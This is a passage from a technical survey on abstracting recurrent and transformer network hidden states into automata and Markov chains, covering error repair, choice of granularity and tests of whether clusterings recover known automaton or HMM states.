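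For each state-input pair, the method then stores the training examples in which the network read that input in that state. A DTMC would keep only transition counts, which can't identify the examples behind an error.

In one film review, the network's prediction changed from positive to negative at the word "lulz", which it had never read in that state during training. To repair such errors, Xie and colleagues insert the rare word into training sentences with the correct label, at a point where the network is in the same state, and then retrain it. The table compares the share of errors this repairs with the share repaired by inserting the word into randomly chosen sentences. It covers 23 errors on toxic comments and 115 on SST, a set of film reviews.

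| Sentences altered | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, RNNRepair | 50% | 66% | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| Toxic comments, random | 44% | 63% | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| SST reviews, RNNRepair | 30% | 52% | 61% | 65% | 65% |
| SST reviews, random | 26% | 22% | 48% | 48% | 61% |

Choosing the sentences by state helped in every case, but much of the gain came from simply adding the word. On SST, random insertion came within about four points of state-based selection when 45 sentences were altered.

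For images, Xie and colleagues compare whole traces. They rotate and shift training images, then select those with traces most similar to a misclassified image's. They tried this on 23 MNIST images that networks often got wrong. After adding 161 selected images to the training set, retrained networks classified 50.9% of the 23 correctly on average, compared with 18.7% after adding 161 random ones and 5.7% with the original training set. They chose the new images to match those 23, so the result shows that the method can fix known errors, but not that it improves the network in general.

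The experiments also show that identifying an abstract state only by its ID number can lose useful information. On MNIST, a linear classifier that received only the ID numbers of the states visited by each image reached 80% accuracy. It reached 97%, close to the network's own 98%, when each ID number was replaced with the share of the state's vectors that received each label.

### The best granularity for each use

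The table lists the best division in each experiment. The first three rows use state similarity, and the text rows are for GRUs.

| Use | Divisions compared | Best division | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring changes between a recording and its copy | 13 grids | (6, 10) | 65,550 |
| Detecting adversarial recordings | 13 grids | (3, 10) | 595 |
| Detecting adversarial images (FGSM) | 13 grids | (3, 80) | 78,259 |
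| Detecting adversarial IMDB reviews | 2 to 10 clusters | 8 clusters | 567 |
| Detecting adversarial Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 2 to 10 clusters | 10 clusters | 48 |
| Finding misclassified images with the LSTM | (3, 10) only | – | 632 |
| Explaining errors to people | 40 clusters only | – | 40 |

The best number of states ranges from 48 to more than 78,000, and network size doesn't explain the difference. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the image LSTM, yet detection worked best with far fewer states. For similarity, the best number depends more on how closely a genuine input should match its reference. Copies of one recording can share very small cells, while different voices need larger ones.

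The number of states also doesn't fully describe granularity. For adversarial recordings, the (3, 10) grid had 595 states and an AUROC of 89.3%, while the (2, 40) grid had 1,221 states and an AUROC of 81.0%. Keeping a third component helped more than cutting two components more finely. The (6, 10) grid, with 65,550 states, reached 75.8%, but the (3, 40) grid, with 26,154, was no better than guessing. The (3, 40) grid's cells are four times narrower on each component, so a small difference between voices is more likely to move a trace into a different cell.

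Past a certain point, extra states help little. For IMDB reviews, going from six clusters to eight increased the GRU's automaton from 46 states to 567 but raised its AUROC by less than two points. Someone reading the automaton would probably prefer the smaller one.

For a new network, it is safest to choose the granularity on one set of inputs and measure performance on another. When the method relies on similarity, it also helps to check how many genuine inputs share no states with their references. If many share none, the grid is too fine for that comparison, even if its states describe the training traces in detail.

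## Do the divisions recover the true states when these are known?

Good results in detecting attacks or finding failures can't show whether a partition has found the true states of the task. Researchers can check this directly if they generate the training data themselves. The data can come from a known automaton or from a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which a chain of unseen states emits visible symbols. With an automaton, the test works as follows:

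1. Train a network on strings labelled by the automaton.
2. Feed new strings to both. After each symbol, record the network's hidden state and the automaton's state.
3. Partition the hidden states without looking at the automaton's states.
4. Check whether each region contains hidden states from only one automaton state, and whether the moves between regions match the automaton's transitions.

A partition can pass the first half of step 4 but fail the second. This happens, for example, if we split each of the "even" and "odd" regions by the second-to-last digit.

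### Networks that seemed to merge states

In *Representing Formal Languages*, an early large study, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, which finite automata can recognise. They used a decoder instead of a partition. The decoder is a classifier trained to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state. They compared each network with the minimal automaton for its language, which is the smallest deterministic automaton that recognises it. These automata had up to 14 states.

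Decoding accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues therefore tried merging automaton states. They tested every pair of states, merged the pair that gave the highest decoding accuracy, and repeated this until two states were left. A few mergers were usually enough for accurate decoding.

They also measured transition accuracy. They decoded the current state, applied the automaton's transition from that state, and counted the result as correct if it matched the decoded next state, after any mergers. This accuracy was also high after a few mergers.

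Many of the mergers made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the procedure merged early two automaton states that both read runs of the letters a to d, but in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, it merged states that represented the same position in the string.

However, merging states makes decoding easier whatever the network does, and accuracy is always 100% when only one state is left. Michalenko and colleagues showed that their mergers gave higher accuracy than random ones, but this is almost guaranteed when mergers are chosen for their accuracy.

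Every state of a minimal automaton is also necessary, because for any two states, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that had really merged two states would therefore misclassify some strings. But training may never have penalised some of these mistakes, because each network was trained on only 1,000 strings, and the rejected ones were made by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted ones.

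### Clusters compared with automaton states

More training gave a better match between the divisions and the true states. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, used 50,000 training strings for each of 59 regular languages and aimed for perfect accuracy on validation strings over three consecutive rounds of training. They trained 1,416 networks (simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs) and kept the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of a separate set of strings correctly. For the LSTMs, they recorded the cell state as well as the hidden state.

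They then clustered about 10,000 hidden vectors per network and measured how far each cluster mixed different automaton states. If p(q) is the share of a cluster's vectors that belong to automaton state q, and the automaton has N states, the cluster's ambiguity is

− Σ over q of p(q) log_N p(q)

A cluster's ambiguity is 0 if all its vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread equally over all N states. For the odd-or-even network, a cluster with 90 "odd" vectors and 10 "even" ones has an ambiguity of 0.47. A partition's ambiguity is the average over its clusters, weighted by their size.

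The table shows how many of the 1,350 networks scored exactly zero. The first two methods are linear classifiers trained on the automaton's states. Mean shift is a clustering method that moves its centres towards dense regions of vectors, and its bandwidth sets the size of the neighbourhood used around each centre.

| Method | What it takes from the automaton | Zero ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | the state for each vector | 1,235 (91%) |
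| Linear discriminant analysis | the state for each vector | 1,003 (74%) |
| k-means with 8N clusters | the number of states | 783 (58%) |
| Mean shift with an eighth of the default bandwidth | nothing | 1,331 (99%) |

The result for mean shift is misleading. Muškardin and colleagues ran it on about 2,500 vectors per network, and it produced as many as 1,500 clusters. A cluster with one vector always has zero ambiguity, so a partition this fine would score well on random vectors too. The k-means result is stronger evidence, because k-means divides 10,000 vectors into only 96 clusters when the automaton has 12 states. The average ambiguity with k-means was 0.018, but the worst network reached 0.67.

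k-means needed at least four clusters per automaton state to reach low ambiguity. One possible reason is that a simple network can keep a separate region for each transition rather than each state. For the odd-or-even network, this would give four regions, one for each combination of parity and last digit. Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from the zero-ambiguity clusterings and found that standard minimisation, which merges states with identical futures, reduced them to the original automata. In those cases, the transitions were right as well as the states.

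How well the clusters matched the true states also depended on the network. GRUs gave the least ambiguous clusters, and simple networks with the ReLU activation function, whose output has no upper limit, gave the most ambiguous. In three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. When a network stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, the ambiguity of its clusters stayed constant.

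The starting weights also mattered. In another experiment, Muškardin and colleagues set the weights by hand so that each network copied an automaton, added random noise and then trained the network. K-means with 8N clusters had zero ambiguity for 90 of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy. The 58% above isn't directly comparable, because it includes networks without perfect accuracy.

### How the states form during training

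In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed the hidden states of a network while it learned the odd-or-even task, which they call streaming parity. The network had 100 hidden units and trained on every string of up to ten digits. After each round of training, they extracted an automaton by treating two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was below 1% of the vectors' standard deviation.

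At first, the small random weights kept the hidden vectors close together, so the automaton had few states and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. At about the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the network's error dropped simultaneously on strings of all lengths. The network remained accurate on strings of 10,000 digits.

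The average distance between hidden vectors never fell during training, so the merging wasn't just an effect of the whole space shrinking. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings lead to nearby hidden states and should produce the same outputs from then on, but only one does. Moving the other string's hidden state closer to the first's also brings its outputs closer to the correct ones, so training tends to pull the two states together.

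In their simplified model of two nearby hidden states, the pair merges if the target outputs agree after every continuation in the training data and

C < N × G^(n − m)

Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances, so it is below 1, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. The right-hand side grows with m, so pairs of long strings merge more easily than pairs that include a short one. More data and smaller initial weights also make merging easier.

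The experiments fitted this account. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output, and pairs merged only above a certain string length. With too little data or large initial weights, the network learned its training strings but did no better than guessing on strings of 100 digits. Its accuracy on these longer strings jumped to 100% when it had enough data and small initial weights.

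A network can thus fit its training data perfectly while having a separate state for each string. A chain built from those strings would describe them well, and we would need to test longer strings to see that the network hadn't learned a finite-state rule.

Even the final automaton had far more than two states, because many pairs that could have merged never did. Minimisation reduced it to the correct two. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour on tasks from random automata with up to seven states. This and the k-means results suggest that extra abstract states are normal even when the network has learned the right rule.

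### Recovering a known random process

Comparison with a known automaton tests deterministic transitions, but a DTMC also needs the right probabilities. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* tests these probabilities on the small transformers it also uses to compare first-order and second-order models. The HMM that generated the training sequences has four hidden states and six symbols. The three settings use the same transition matrix and differ only in how informative the symbols are. For example, the first hidden state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the clearest setting and 24% in the hardest. All five transformers trained in each setting came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible prediction.

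The procedure uses 800 further sequences. It applies k-means with four clusters to the transformer's activations (the vectors it computes at each position) from 60% of these sequences, and pairs each cluster with a hidden state using the known labels. It then fixes the clusters and counts the transitions between them in another 20% of the sequences. Let T be the true matrix and T̂ the estimated one. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the four rows:

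1/4 × Σ over i, j of T(i, j) ln( T(i, j) / T̂(i, j) )

The error is zero only if the two matrices are the same. A matrix with 1/4 in every entry would have an error of about 0.367. The table compares the trained transformers with three controls: the same clustering applied to an untrained transformer, the recovered labels in shuffled order, and random labels. The last two columns show how often the clusters match the true hidden state and how often the best possible guess from the earlier symbols does.

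| Symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled | Random | Right state | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 | 49% | 56% |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 | 43% | 52% |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 | 29% | 38% |

In the clearest setting, the recovered matrix was much better than chance, but training barely improved it. An untrained transformer already retains some information about recent symbols, which is enough to show roughly which state the process is in. Training made a clear difference only in the middle setting, where it lowered the error in all five runs. In the hardest setting, the matrix was no better than one built from random labels. There was little to recover, since always guessing the most common hidden state would be right about 37% of the time.

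Wrong labels also distort the matrix. Suppose a two-state chain stays where it is with probability 0.9, and each label is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two successive labels then agree with probability

0.9 × (0.8² + 0.2²) + 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.644

The estimated chain therefore changes state far too often, however many transitions go into the count.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* also checks whether the clusters affect the transformer's output. It replaces the activation at one position with the centre of a chosen cluster and measures how far the predictions diverge from the symbols that the matching hidden state would emit. In the clearest setting, the divergence fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right centre and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. In the hardest setting, the right and wrong centres gave almost the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

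Swapping in real activations from other sequences gave a similar pattern. In the clearest setting, an activation from the same cluster changed the output by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.236 for one from a different cluster. In the hardest setting, the two averages differed by only 0.002.

Two further checks make the failures more convincing. A sparse autoencoder, which represents activations with a small number of active features, didn't improve recovery in any setting. With a second transition matrix, the error again rose as the symbols became less informative, from 0.158 to 0.324 and then 0.466. The last of these was worse than the 0.408 for random labels.

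### What carries over to recurrent networks

The untrained control is just as necessary for recurrent networks, because even before training their hidden states also cluster by recent input. A chain that matches the true process is evidence of learning only if it matches better than a chain built from the same network with its initial weights.

Swapping is a stronger test in a recurrent network than in a transformer. A transformer can attend to earlier positions, so much of the history remains available after one activation is changed. A recurrent network passes on only its hidden state (and, in an LSTM, its cell state). Replacing this vector with another from the same region would therefore show whether the two give the same output now and lead to the same regions later, which would directly test lumpability for the sampled hidden states.

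The error figures may not carry over to recurrent networks. A transformer's next activation depends on more than the current one and the next symbol, so a four-state chain might suit a recurrent network better. The test also gives k-means the correct number of states, which no one knows for a speech recogniser.

### Clear clusters without known transitions

Some studies check only whether the clusters are well separated. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* applies k-means with seven clusters to networks that sort spoken requests into seven intents, such as playing music or rating a book. It measures separation with the silhouette score. For a vector whose average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is

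(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the vector is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it lies between two clusters. For one GRU, the average score was 0.57 in a plot and 0.52 in a table. Final hidden states alone scored between 0.72 and 0.83 across the networks tested.

The silhouette score is weaker evidence than a comparison with known states, because it uses neither labels nor transitions. An untrained odd-or-even network that shrinks distances strongly would have two tight clusters of hidden states, one for each last digit, and a silhouette score close to 1. But on random strings, each cluster would be an equal mixture of even and odd cases.

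The intents are also labels for whole sentences, so they give little information about which regions a sentence should pass through. On a second dataset, where about 74% of the requests had the same intent, most of the rare intents didn't form clusters of their own.

### When there is no finite set of true states

For some processes, even a perfect network would have no finite set of states to recover. The observer of an HMM sees only the symbols, so the best summary of the past is a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If b(i) is the belief in state i before symbol x appears, and E(i, x) is the probability that state i emits x, the belief in state j at the next step is

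b'(j) = Σ over i of b(i) E(i, x) T(i, j) / Σ over i of b(i) E(i, x)

Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9. A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Starting from 0.5, the belief in A after a run of 1s is

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in A | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.835 | 0.862 | 0.869 | 0.872 |

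The belief never repeats, so a network that tracks it exactly needs infinitely many hidden states, although the process has only two. Each belief also gives a different probability for the next symbol, so each is a separate causal state.

Cutting the beliefs at 0.5 gives two regions, "probably A" and "probably B", but these don't behave like the two hidden states. After a single 1, a 0 lowers the belief from 0.74 to 0.43, which moves it into the other region. After four 1s, a 0 lowers it only from 0.87 to 0.60, so it stays in the same region. This partition therefore lacks input determinism even though the network makes no mistakes.

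If the symbols identify the hidden state with certainty, the belief takes only finitely many values. This helps explain why recovery in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* got worse as the symbols became less informative. The paper cites Shai and colleagues (2024), who found that transformers can represent the geometry of these beliefs. It also cites Torre and colleagues (2025), who found that recurrent networks trained to imitate HMMs reproduce the random switching through continuous dynamics.

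A finite chain can still be a good approximation. After three 1s, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.717, and further 1s never raise it above 0.723, so merging all the longer runs barely affects the predictions.

Counting is harder to approximate with a finite number of states. No finite automaton can recognise the language of balanced brackets, for example, because the number of open brackets has no limit. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) also tested clustering on such context-free languages and found that it became substantially less accurate. They conclude that clustering is unreliable for networks that process natural language. That may be too pessimistic for text in which nesting is rarely deep, since a finite model can have a separate state for each of the first few levels.
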